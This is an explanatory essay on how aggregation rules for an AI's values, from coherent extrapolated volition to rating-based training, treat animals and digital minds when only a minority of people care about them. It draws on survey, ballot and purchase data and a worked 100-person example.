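# Combining humanity's values in an AI when only some people care about non-humans

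## The problem: non-humans have no vote, and only some people speak for them

In AI ethics, value aggregation means deriving an AI system's goals from the values of many people rather than from those of its developers. It ranges from modest practices, such as training a chatbot on the judgments of paid raters, to ambitious proposals, most notably that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. Social choice theory, which dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on voting, studies how to turn many individual views into one group decision.

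Most such proposals combine only the values of humans. But a powerful AI would also affect animals, and perhaps digital minds (conscious AI systems or simulated beings). Some people have a cosmopolitan concern, meaning that they care about the welfare, for its own sake, of any being that can fare well or badly, whatever its species or whatever it is made of. Many others care little about non-humans. Since non-humans have no vote, how they fare under these proposals depends on how much the people who speak for them care.

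### Why combine people's values at all

Developers already combine people's values when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method for shaping a model's behaviour after its initial training, human annotators judge the model's outputs. Developers fit a scoring function to those judgments, then train the model towards outputs that score well. Annotators disagree, so the scoring function has to balance their judgments in some way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a "hidden ballot" inside the training objective. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the usual method settles disagreement between annotators only implicitly.

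The same goes for constitutional AI, in which developers align a model with a written list of values. Choosing that list from people's preferences amounts to an election with several winners, where the candidates are values. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes the task as finding fair principles for including the different values that people hold. Even if designers don't deliberately choose a rule for doing this, their code will implement one.

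For a much more powerful AI, the reasons become moral and political. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the programmers of such a system are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting goals. Slavery once seemed normal, and he worried that people who wrote their present morality into a lasting AI would preserve mistakes they had not yet noticed. He listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that might one day look like crimes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle.

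Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the reasons differently. The first is the procedural one that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The second is that designers may want to avoid settling ethics themselves, and can do so by deferring to society. The third is the hope that a crowd judges better than one person, though Baum pointed out that this requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. The procedural reason is the most persuasive, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with a human-only vote, because a decision about how to run a poultry farm affects the hens more than it affects most voters.

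### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the most ambitious proposal of this kind and the one that critics discuss most. Under CEV, an AI would extrapolate people's wishes, meaning it would work out what they would want with more knowledge, more time to think and better self-understanding. It would then act on the extrapolated wishes where they agree.

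In an example from Arbital, a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, and you bring that because you expect your friend would ask for it if they knew. Here you extrapolate what your friend would want with better information, but there are other ways to extrapolate. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly for the public good, might drop the idea on seeing how much of it came from bitterness towards the people who wear them. Yudkowsky's original definition also includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so the extrapolation takes in their influence on one another.

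"Coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated values largely agree. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want a superintelligence not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people would go on disagreeing about them. Agreement depends on the strength of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong wish held by few can offset a weak wish held by many. The extrapolation base, the set of beings whose values the AI extrapolates and combines, consists of all humans now alive.

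Nobody knows how to build CEV. Arbital calls it far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI and suggests it as something a project might agree to try second. More recent writers have moved away from it. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, objects that CEV cannot determine what is correct without solving the entire extrapolation problem. It proposes starting from minimum requirements, two of which, accuracy and competence, developers can check today. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate to, and aims at a plurality of goals held by many different actors. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will run CEV soon, but the question about non-humans remains, because a less ambitious scheme must also settle whose values to include and what to do when they conflict.

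### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum broke the design of any such system into three choices.

Standing is the question of whose values or interests the procedure counts directly. Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to go from its passengers, and it speeds up because they want to arrive early. The people who breathe the extra pollution have no standing, so the car doesn't learn from them. Baum discussed others to whom a designer might give or deny standing, including children, future generations, animals, ecosystems and AI systems.

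Measurement means determining what each of those counted wants. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would hurry, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Either result is arguably her real view. Someone who condemns factory farming but buys its products could easily show the same split, and an AI that studied their purchases would then find less concern for animals than one that asked them. Extrapolation is a third way to measure, and its results are harder to predict.

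Aggregation turns individuals' values into one set of goals, and the procedure for doing this is called the aggregation rule. Even with only three voters, majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If the first voter ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Taking account of how strongly each voter feels can resolve this, but it requires comparing strength of feeling between people.

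Baum argued that designers cannot leave the choice of who has standing to the AI or to a vote, because a vote on who may vote already needs voters. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. CEV relies on this kind of delegation. Yudkowsky would start from existing humans and let the majority of their extrapolated wishes decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. That may turn out well for chimpanzees, but someone else would have chosen the electorate that decides. Baum granted that combining people's values can reduce how far designers impose their own ethics. It cannot prevent this entirely, partly because designers must still choose who has standing.

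### Concern at second hand

If only humans have standing, the procedure counts a non-human's interests only if some human cares about them. Adrià Moret made this point against CEV in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. An AI that followed CEV would weigh the interests of animals and digital minds only as far as extrapolated humans cared about them.

Baum offered a case much closer to present technology. Robots already manage livestock on some farms. A robot that learns its values from humans alone could continue the animals' present treatment, or worsen it if the robot learned from callous managers and replaced farmhands with some sympathy for the animals. The two outcomes differ because the robot learned from different humans, even though the animals and their capacity to suffer are the same.

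The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more hopeful. Moret reports his view that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that an AI which plans further ahead than people do might serve those preferences better than people do now. Russell also doubts that humans have reason to build a machine that cares more about animals than they do themselves. Whether non-humans should count directly is a separate dispute, but even on his view, a human-only procedure gives animals only as much weight as human preferences give them.

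Non-humans also can't press for a larger share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how likely humanity is to reach a very good future, notes that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and built movements. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, but chickens can't do any of those things. Digital minds might be able to speak, but their makers could design them never to complain.

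Yudkowsky imagined a case in which only 20% of people turn out to care about niceness once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The rest might vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would pass because only the 20% would mind it and the other voters would lose nothing. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to add a prohibition, because he thought programmers would make the procedure pointless if they adjusted it until it gave the answer they wanted. The case is uncomfortable because the rule could pass even if most of its supporters did not want anybody tortured and simply did not care.

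How well non-humans are protected therefore depends on how many people care about them, how strongly those people care, and how the procedure combines their values with everyone else's. A society where everybody cares slightly may contain the same total concern as one where a tenth of the people care intensely, yet a rule that protects animals in one may fail to protect them in the other. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, also warned that interested parties could manipulate society's values to bias an AI built on them. An industry that profits from a harmful practice could pay for such a campaign, and animals have no money to fund a response.

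### What people want, and how much of it

When there are resources to divide, it matters how a person's satisfaction grows with resources, as well as how strongly they care. If their values are linear, every unit adds the same amount, as when the value of x units is x. If their values are diminishing, each further unit adds less than the one before. For example, when the value of x units is the square root of x, the first unit adds 1 and the hundredth adds about 0.05.

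People value extra food, shelter and comfort less as they get more of them. A wish for as many happy beings as possible is linear, or close to it. Forethought accepts that self-interested wants usually diminish fast and altruistic ones more slowly, but warns against equating self-interested with diminishing and altruistic with linear. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Concern for animals can diminish too: someone who wants every hen out of a cage may want nothing further once that happens. The difference matters to a minority because people with diminishing values have little use for their last units of resources, while people with linear values want the last units as much as the first.

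A second distinction is between shared ends, which several people value, and private ends, which only one person values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates the extremes by imagining people who each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which they all value to some degree. Most real aims lie somewhere between. Money spent on a shared end satisfies everyone who holds it, whoever paid. Non-human welfare is a shared end among people with cosmopolitan concern, but it is not an end at all for people who are indifferent to it.

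### A running example

An invented society of 100 humans lets us compare aggregation rules on the same facts. Ten hold cosmopolitan concern. The other 90 are indifferent to non-humans, meaning they neither wish them harm nor mind if they are harmed. The society faces two decisions.

| | The 10 with cosmopolitan concern | The 90 who are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: a harmful practice | Each puts 0.20 of their concern on ending it | Each puts 0.01 of their concern on keeping it |
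| Case 2: dividing 100 units of resources | They want the units spent on non-human welfare | They want the units for other things |

In Case 1, the practice hurts non-humans and gives the 90 a minor benefit. It could be a cheap way of raising animals or of running conscious software. Each person has one unit of concern to divide among all the issues the society faces, so each of the 90 has 0.99 left for other issues and each of the 10 has 0.80. This way of measuring concern stops people from gaining influence by claiming stronger feelings about everything, but it assumes that everyone cares the same amount in total.

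None of the numbers in Case 1 represents the non-humans themselves. The numbers would be the same whether the practice hurt a thousand animals or ten billion, unless some of the 100 people changed how they spread their concern.

In Case 1 the practice either continues or stops, but in Case 2 the society can compromise by giving non-human welfare any amount from 0 to 100 units. The units might be parts of a public budget or, on the scale that writers about superintelligence have in mind, star systems. The 10 share one goal, while the 90 have mostly private goals. The example leaves open whether the 90 value additional units linearly or with diminishing returns, because some rules give very different divisions depending on which is true.

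## How many people care about non-humans, and how strongly

The result of an aggregation rule depends on how many people care about non-humans, how much weight they give that concern, and whether everyone else opposes what these people want or is indifferent. A concern's weight is its share of everything a person cares about, including family, money and health. In Case 1 of the running example, 10 people each put a weight of 0.20 on ending the practice, and the other 90 each put 0.01 on keeping it.

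Researchers know more about how many people care about non-humans than about how strongly they care. But the share of people who appear to care about animals ranges from about 3% to 86%, depending on what counts as caring.

### What people say about animals

Large majorities in rich countries tell pollsters that they care about farm animals. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a 2016 review, reports that 71% of respondents in an Australian study agreed that "farm animal welfare is an important consideration", and that 68% in Scotland and 86% in the Netherlands were concerned about it.

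The same answers give a rough idea of how strongly people care. The Scottish figure consists of 48% who were "concerned" and 20% who were "strongly concerned", while the Dutch split almost evenly between "somewhat" and "very". But a person can be strongly concerned about many things at once, and these answers don't show what anyone would give up for a hen, so we can't use them to get a number like the 0.20 in the example.

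Comparisons between countries are rarer. For *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues asked 6,665 people in 36 countries to place 30 entities, including relatives, strangers, villains, animals and plants, in a set of nested circles. An entity scored 3 in the innermost circle and 0 outside all the circles. People's total scores averaged 45.93 out of a possible 90. Only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries, so a person's nationality was a poor predictor of how widely their concern extended.

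That suggests people with wide concern live almost everywhere, which would be encouraging for a worldwide procedure. But the participants came from universities and were under 22 on average, and students from different countries may have more in common than their compatriots do. The total score also doesn't separate concern for animals from concern for people. The 30 entities fall into ten categories of three, and six of the categories are human. Someone who put every human except the villains in the innermost circle and left out everything else, including every animal and plant, would score 45, which is almost exactly the average.

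### What people say about digital minds

The best evidence on digital minds comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run in the United States since 2021. Support was lower for stronger commitments. In the first wave, of 1,232 adults, 74.9% agreed that sentient AIs (AIs capable of feeling) deserve respect, and 48.3% agreed that they belong in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count morally. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023 and found that 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AIs.

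Anthis and colleagues also found 44.6% support for including sentient AIs in the moral circle, compared with 36.2% for AIs in general. This gap is surprisingly small, since people with cosmopolitan concern should care a great deal about whether an AI is sentient. Perhaps some respondents already assume that AIs have feelings, or answered without thinking much about the distinction.

The percentages are also higher than a plain head count would give. In the AIMS reports, agreement includes people who only "somewhat agree", and the researchers leave out anyone who chose "no opinion". If 40 of 100 people agree, 40 disagree and 20 have no opinion, the published figure is 50% agreement.

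Much of this concern is also conditional. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported on the 2024 wave, a representative sample of 1,099 US adults, of whom 17% believed that sentient AIs already exist, 45% believed that they don't, and 38% were unsure. If someone would protect a sentient AI but is certain that none exist, their concern won't affect the result of an aggregation rule until they change their mind about whether any exist.

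Survey results also depend on how researchers recruit participants. Pauketat and her co-authors put the same questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 57% in that group and 66% in the representative sample. The Prolific group had twice the proportion of vegetarians and vegans, yet it expressed less moral concern for AI. So, at least at the level of whole samples, concern for animals doesn't reliably predict concern for digital minds. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) adds another reason for caution, noting that a similar Sentience Institute survey on factory farming failed to replicate.

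### What people vote for

Ballots on animal welfare are a firmer measure, because the result becomes law. California's Proposition 12 set minimum living space for egg-laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and banned the sale of eggs and meat from animals kept in less space. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2018) records 7,551,434 votes in favour, or 62.7%. A similar proposal in Massachusetts won 78% of the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Cage-Free-Egg Laws Spur Cage Match Between States* (2018).

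In September 2022, Swiss voters rejected a more demanding proposal. It would have abolished factory farming over a transition of up to 25 years, given cows, pigs and chickens regular access to the outdoors, and applied the new standards to imports. According to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, 37.1% voted yes. In February of that year, 20.9% had voted for an initiative to ban experiments on animals and humans.

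The two votes don't show that Californians care more about animals than the Swiss do, because the Swiss proposal would have required more and the campaigns differed. According to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2018)*, supporters of the California measure raised $13.31 million. No farming trade association formed a committee to fight it, and the opposing committee, run by an animal rights group, raised $689,279. In Switzerland, the opposition had significantly greater resources, Philipp Ryf, who co-led the campaign for the initiative, wrote in *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland*. The main public argument there was over whether Swiss animal welfare law was already strict enough, so a voter could care about hens and still vote no.

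Some Californians who voted no on Proposition 12 also cared about animals. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) opposed the measure because it would leave hens in conditions the group considered abhorrent. Some who voted yes may have been worried about their own health, since the measure's text also presented close confinement as a threat to consumers' health.

An AI that worked out everyone's values would have to include people who didn't vote, and nobody knows how they would have voted. The yes votes in California came from about 30% of the adults eligible to register. In Switzerland, where turnout was 52.3%, the yes votes on factory farming came from about 19% of the electorate.

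### What people buy, eat and give

Californians showed much less support for hens when shopping than when voting. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched local results for Proposition 12 with sales records from 877 stores that sold both caged and cage-free eggs. In 2018 only about 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free, and they cost $1.37 more per dozen on average. In the average precinct, the share of votes for Proposition 12 was 47 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of egg sales.

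Giving up meat is a bigger change than buying more expensive eggs, and fewer people do it. In the 2024 AIMS sample, 2.5% were vegetarian, 0.5% were vegan and 90% ate meat. Gallup found in 2023 that fewer than 5% of US adults were vegetarian or vegan. These figures don't isolate concern for animals, because Americans who told Gallup they had cut back on meat typically gave health or environmental reasons.

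There is little evidence on donations. Vukina et al. cite an internet survey by Norwood et al. (2019) about causes such as better treatment of beef cattle. Close to 20% of respondents would vote for a law but would not give any of their own money.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Understanding the consumer-citizen gap in Chinese public attitudes toward farm animal welfare* cites a survey across the United Kingdom and six other countries in which 73% of people said they were interested in animal welfare, while 39% considered it when buying meat.

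### Why the measures disagree

Much of the difference between what people tell pollsters, how they vote and what they eat comes from how much they have to give up. Telling a pollster that animals matter requires no sacrifice, so a person can approve of every good cause on the list. Voters give up a little, because they will pay higher prices if the measure passes. Californians eat about 300 eggs a year each, so a premium of $1.37 per dozen comes to about $34 a year. Changing your diet means giving up more, in habit and convenience as well as money, regardless of what anyone else does.

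There is also a difference in what the money buys. Vukina and his co-authors set this out in a simple model. Suppose a shopper would pay λ dollars to spare hens the confinement that goes into one dozen eggs, and cage-free eggs cost p dollars more. The shopper buys cage-free only if λ is at least p. A ban, however, changes the shopper's own dozen and also the N dozens that other people would have bought from caged hens. The shopper therefore gains from a ban if

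λ × (N + 1) ≥ p, or equivalently λ ≥ p / (N + 1).

With a premium of $1.37 per dozen and 10,000 other buyers, a person would buy cage-free eggs only if their λ were above $1.37 per dozen, but would support a ban on caged eggs if it were above about 0.014 cents. Someone whose λ is one cent would therefore buy caged eggs every week and vote to ban them, and the two choices are consistent.

The model implies that in a market as large as California's, the voting threshold is so close to zero that nearly everyone who cares about hens at all should vote yes. Taken literally, this would mean the 37% who voted no don't care. That is too simple, given PETA's position, but the model does show how little concern a yes vote requires.

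An earlier experiment casts doubt on this explanation. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) offered people real snacks for real money, including a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens. Participants then voted on whether to ban that cookie for their group. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks, so the gap can't arise only because vegans vote but don't buy eggs.

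Better information about the eggs narrowed the gap between votes and purchases, though Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, put the remaining difference at 15 to 20 percentage points. The researchers also varied group size from about five people to about fifty. The gap was larger in the small groups, although it should grow with group size if people vote for bans because a ban affects more than their own purchases.

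Vukina and his co-authors couldn't test that prediction because they had data from only one statewide vote. They did find larger gaps where cage-free eggs carried a higher price premium, as their model predicts, but almost any theory would predict that, since people buy less of something when it costs more. Their account of the gap is plausible, but the most direct test of it so far went against it.

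Lusk and his co-authors were left with the possibility that people have different preferences as citizens and as shoppers. *The Supply Chain's Role in Improving Animal Welfare* argues more harshly that votes for animal welfare may be "cheap talk" unless people also support the farmers who meet the higher standards.

The dispute determines which behaviour an AI should learn from. If Vukina and his co-authors are right, shopping records understate how much people care, and votes are the better guide. If people vote for protections without intending to bear the expense, an AI that relied on votes would overstate how much they care. And if people have two sets of preferences, they have no single level of concern to measure, so the AI's designers must choose between the preferences people show as voters and those they show as shoppers.

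### Widespread weak concern and concentrated strong concern

On any of these readings, many more people care a little about farm animals than care a lot. A majority will say that farm animals matter and may vote to improve their lives for a few dollars a month. A much smaller group will voluntarily pay more or give up meat. A majority with slight concern can win a vote that a committed minority would lose, but the minority may have more to offer in a bargain because it will give up other things for the animals. People with slight concern may also achieve more together than separately.

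In the running example, ten people in a hundred belong to the committed group and the other 90 care nothing for non-humans. Ten percent is a reasonable guess for farm animals, since it lies between the 3% of Americans who avoid meat and fish and the 15% of Californian eggs that were cage-free. But in a real society, many of the other 90 would put a small weight on ending the practice, perhaps larger than the benefit they get from it.

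Hardly any of the opposition seems to come from people who want animals to suffer. The Swiss government recommended a no vote because the proposal would breach trade agreements and raise farmers' costs and food prices, according to PoultryMed's *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming* (2022). These are minor interests for most shoppers, like the 0.01 in Case 1, but farmers' livelihoods depend on them. In Paul and colleagues' experiment, between 22% and 43% of the people who had bought a cookie bought nothing once the ban removed the cheap one, and egg producers fear that their customers will do the same. A realistic population would therefore include a small group with a strong reason to oppose the change, even if they don't wish animals harm.

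Support among Americans for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 66% in 2024. Some supporters may want to prevent the suffering of beings that can't protect themselves, and others may fear those beings. Both motives are reasons to support a ban, but they would lead to very different treatment of any sentient AI that someone built anyway.

### The figures nobody has

No survey or ballot described here measured weight in the example's sense. Measuring it would require asking people to divide a fixed amount of concern among animals, digital minds and everything else they care about, then checking their answers against choices that required them to give something up. The cage-free premium comes closest, but it covers only one product and one kind of animal.

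There is less evidence about how much people care about digital minds. The AIMS surveys cover only the United States, and there is no equivalent of egg sales or the Proposition 12 vote to compare with people's answers. If support for AI rights fell as much between surveys and purchases as support for hens does between votes and purchases, the share of people who favour legal rights would drop from 38% to below 10%. This is only an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

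Most of humanity also lives in countries where researchers have asked little about either subject. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, including Bangladesh, Bolivia, Kenya and Pakistan, but it analyses whether respondents think AI is good or bad for humanity, not whether they think AIs themselves could matter. About 12% of respondents had never heard of AI. CEV would extrapolate these people's values along with everyone else's, but nobody yet knows what they think about digital minds, or whether they have any view to extrapolate from.

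## Voting, averaging and adding up preferences

Even if designers knew exactly how many people care about non-humans and how strongly, they would still have to choose a rule for combining people's preferences. The simplest rules involve no negotiation. Each person supplies a vote, a number or a set of wishes, and a formula computes the result. Different formulas give opposite results for the 100 people in the running example.

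| Rule | What each person supplies | What the rule does | Case 1 | Case 2, linear values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One vote | Counts votes | Practice continues, 90 to 10 | Depends on the ballot |
| Sum of strengths | The weight they put on the issue | Adds the weights | Practice ends, 2.0 to 0.9 | All 100 units for non-humans, or none |
| Sum after rescaling each issue | The same weight, stretched to a full point | Adds the points | Practice continues, 90 to 10 | Same as the plain sum |
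| Lottery | All their wishes | Draws one person, whose wishes rule | 10% chance that it ends | 10% chance of all 100 units |

### Counting votes

Majority vote keeps the harmful practice in Case 1. The ballots don't record that each of the 10 cares twenty times as much as each of the 90, and the practice would survive even if its benefit to the majority were a thousand times smaller.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay on the outcomes of various goals for a powerful AI, gives an extreme example of majority rule. The AI in the example follows the Condorcet criterion, under which an option wins if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%. The AI would then hurt the 49% as much as possible. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would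 drop the idea, because persecuting half a country risks civil war. A powerful AI could remove that risk, and the majority would then have no reason to hold back. Animals have never been able to threaten a civil war, so they already live under majority rule without this protection.

Majority rule is better for non-humans when concern for them is weak but common. If 41 of the 90 give their 0.01 to ending the practice instead of keeping it, the vote to end it wins 51 to 49. California's Proposition 12 passed with the votes of many people who wouldn't pay extra for cage-free eggs in a shop.

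In Case 2, the result depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose each of the 90 has a different private end and everyone votes for their favourite use of the 100 units. Non-human welfare gets ten votes and each private end gets one, so all 100 units go to non-humans. If the ballot also includes sharing the units equally among the 90, that option wins 90 to 10 and non-humans get nothing.

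### Adding up strengths

A sum uses the information that a vote throws away. In Case 1 the totals are

ending the practice: 10 × 0.20 = 2.0
keeping the practice: 90 × 0.01 = 0.9

so the practice ends. The break-even point is 0.09 per cosmopolitan, since 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. Below that, the majority's small benefits add up to more.

The best-known argument for adding up preferences is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on it. The theorem assumes that society's preferences meet the usual standards of consistent choice under uncertainty, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Society must then be maximising a weighted sum of its members' values. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, which determine the outcome in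 Case 1.

A few strong opponents would also change the result. If four of the 90 were farmers who each put 0.30 on keeping the practice, the total for keeping it would be 4 × 0.30 + 86 × 0.01 = 2.06, just enough to save it.

The bigger difficulty is that the result depends on the scale. Designers could rescale each person's values on this one issue, so that the outcome the person prefers scores 1 and the other scores 0. Each of the 90 then adds one point for keeping the practice and each of the 10 adds one point for ending it, so the majority wins by 90 to 10 again, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A score of 1 now stands for the most a person could gain on this issue, rather than for all of that person's concern.

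Neither scale is neutral. Rescaling each issue makes a weak preference count as much as a strong one, while the fixed budget of concern assumes everyone cares the same amount in total. There is no agreed way to check this assumption, because nobody can observe two people's feelings on a common scale.

More elaborate rescaling can go badly wrong. One method rescales everyone's values so that they have the same variance (a measure of spread) across all the options open to the AI. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a man, Bob, who gives one option the top score and every other option the bottom score. With a million options, rescaling makes Bob's favourite worth about 1,000 more to him than any alternative. For someone who rates half of the options high and half low, the gap is only 2, so Bob outvotes almost 500 such people. A superintelligence would have so many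 more options that Bob would outvote billions. A person who wants as many beings as possible to live well would lose to Bob, because countless slightly different worlds would suit them almost equally.

### Dividing resources by a sum

In Case 2, suppose that values are linear and that each person gains 1 from every unit spent on something they want. If the 90 have private ends, a unit spent on one of them satisfies one person, but a unit spent on non-human welfare satisfies all ten cosmopolitans at once. With x units for non-humans, the total is

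10x + (100 − x) = 100 + 9x

which is largest when x is 100. Non-humans get everything, and 90% of the population gets nothing.

Now suppose that the 90 all want the same thing, such as a monument. The total becomes

10x + 90(100 − x) = 9,000 − 80x

which is largest when x is 0, so non-humans get nothing. What matters is whether any rival end has more supporters than non-human welfare does. Even if only eleven of the 90 wanted the monument and the rest had private ends, the monument would take all 100 units.

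These results are less extreme if each extra unit adds less value than the last, but the contrast remains. If everyone values x units at the square root of x, the sum is largest when non-humans get about 53 units when competing with private ends, or about 1.2 units when competing with a single shared end.

### Drawing a name

Designers could also pick one person at random and let that person's wishes rule, a method economists call random dictatorship. In Case 2, this gives non-humans a 10% chance of getting all 100 units. Cosmopolitans rate this as highly as a guaranteed 10 units if their values are linear. People who mainly want to prevent the worst suffering may dislike the gamble, since there's a 90% chance that non-humans get nothing.

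The lottery's one great merit is that nobody gains by lying. If your name comes up, you want the AI to have your real wishes, and if it doesn't, your answer makes no difference. Its drawback is that it can satisfy less concern than other methods. In Case 1, the practice has only a 10% chance of ending, so the lottery satisfies on average 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01 units of concern. Tossing a coin would satisfy 1.45 on average, and adding up preferences satisfies 2.0.

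Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a lottery achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible total. That happens when a small group cares a great deal and the overwhelming majority leans slightly the other way, as in Case 1. They didn't find this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot responses, where the lottery's losses were limited. Concern for farm animals looks much more like the worst case than those choices do.

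### Averaging moral preferences

The Moral Machine project asked millions of people what a self-driving car should do when an accident is unavoidable, for example whether to sacrifice its passengers or some pedestrians. In 2018 Noothigattu and others proposed a way to turn such answers into a decision procedure. Their method represents each person's morality as a vector, a list of weights on features of the outcome, and averages the vectors. The car then scores each option with the average weights and chooses the one with the higher score.

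Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, tested this idea on a simple model. The population has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same vector. All vectors have the same length, so nobody gains influence by reporting larger numbers. If you draw the two groups' vectors as arrows from one point, a wider angle between them means the groups dispute more decisions. The average is an arrow between them, closer to the majority's.

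Even when everybody is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputes than its share of the population. That share is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. A 10% minority wins nearly 10% of the disputes when the groups almost agree, 7% when the arrows are at right angles and about 2% when they are 150 degrees apart. The share falls because opposed arrows largely cancel, leaving an average that points the majority's way. In a summary of the work, Feffer (2023) noted that even a 30% minority could win close to none of the disputes if the groups were almost diametrically opposed.

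If people answer strategically, the minority does even worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true view. Feffer and colleagues looked for equilibria, pairs of reports where neither group would gain by changing its own, and found that the majority wins every dispute in all of them. With a 10% minority, an equilibrium exists unless the groups' views are within about six degrees of being directly opposed.

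Honest averaging may still suit non-humans better than these figures suggest. People who are truly indifferent to animals give them a weight of zero, which dilutes the minority's weight but doesn't cancel it. A car with the averaged vector would brake for a deer whenever braking had no downside for people. Feffer and colleagues considered the median as an alternative. If designers took the median of each weight separately, the weight on animals would be the majority's zero, and nothing in the car's weights would favor braking for the deer.

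### Training on ratings as a hidden vote

People who rate a language model's responses rarely supply anything as detailed as a vector. They usually see two responses and pick one. Developers then fit the scoring function, r, most often with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the 100 people in Case 1 compared a response that recommends ending the practice with one that recommends keeping it, 10% would choose ending it. The fitted score for keeping it would be about 2.2 higher. A model that picked responses with the fitted probabilities would recommend ending the practice 10% of the time, like the lottery, but one trained hard towards the higher score would always recommend keeping it, like a majority vote.

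With more than two responses, this kind of training instead implicitly ranks them by Borda count, a voting score equal to a response's average chance of beating the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming plenty of data and a scoring function flexible enough to give any response any score.

They illustrated the danger with a chatbot that advises high-school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled ratings therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly harms the students who need the money. Like the ten cosmopolitans, the low-income students are outnumbered, but they are speaking for themselves rather than for others.

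Borda counts also depend on which alternatives raters see. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which eggs to buy. Of 100 raters, 90 rank "buy caged" first, "buy cage-free" second and "give up eggs" last. The other ten rank cage-free first, giving up eggs second and caged last. Caged eggs win 90% of their comparisons and come top. If the developer's sample instead contains nine differently worded versions of "give up eggs", cage-free wins 10% of its comparisons with caged and all of its comparisons with the nine versions. Its average is then 91%, so it overtakes caged, which stays at 90%, even though no rater has changed their mind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this weakness and a repair, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. The survey also notes that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before fitting the scores.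 Training then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, and the ten raters have no effect.

### How much strength of feeling survives

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when each rater picks the response they like better, no method can always recover people's average satisfaction from comparisons alone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises the same problem with current practice, in which a comparison doesn't record why a rater chose a response or how strongly they preferred it.

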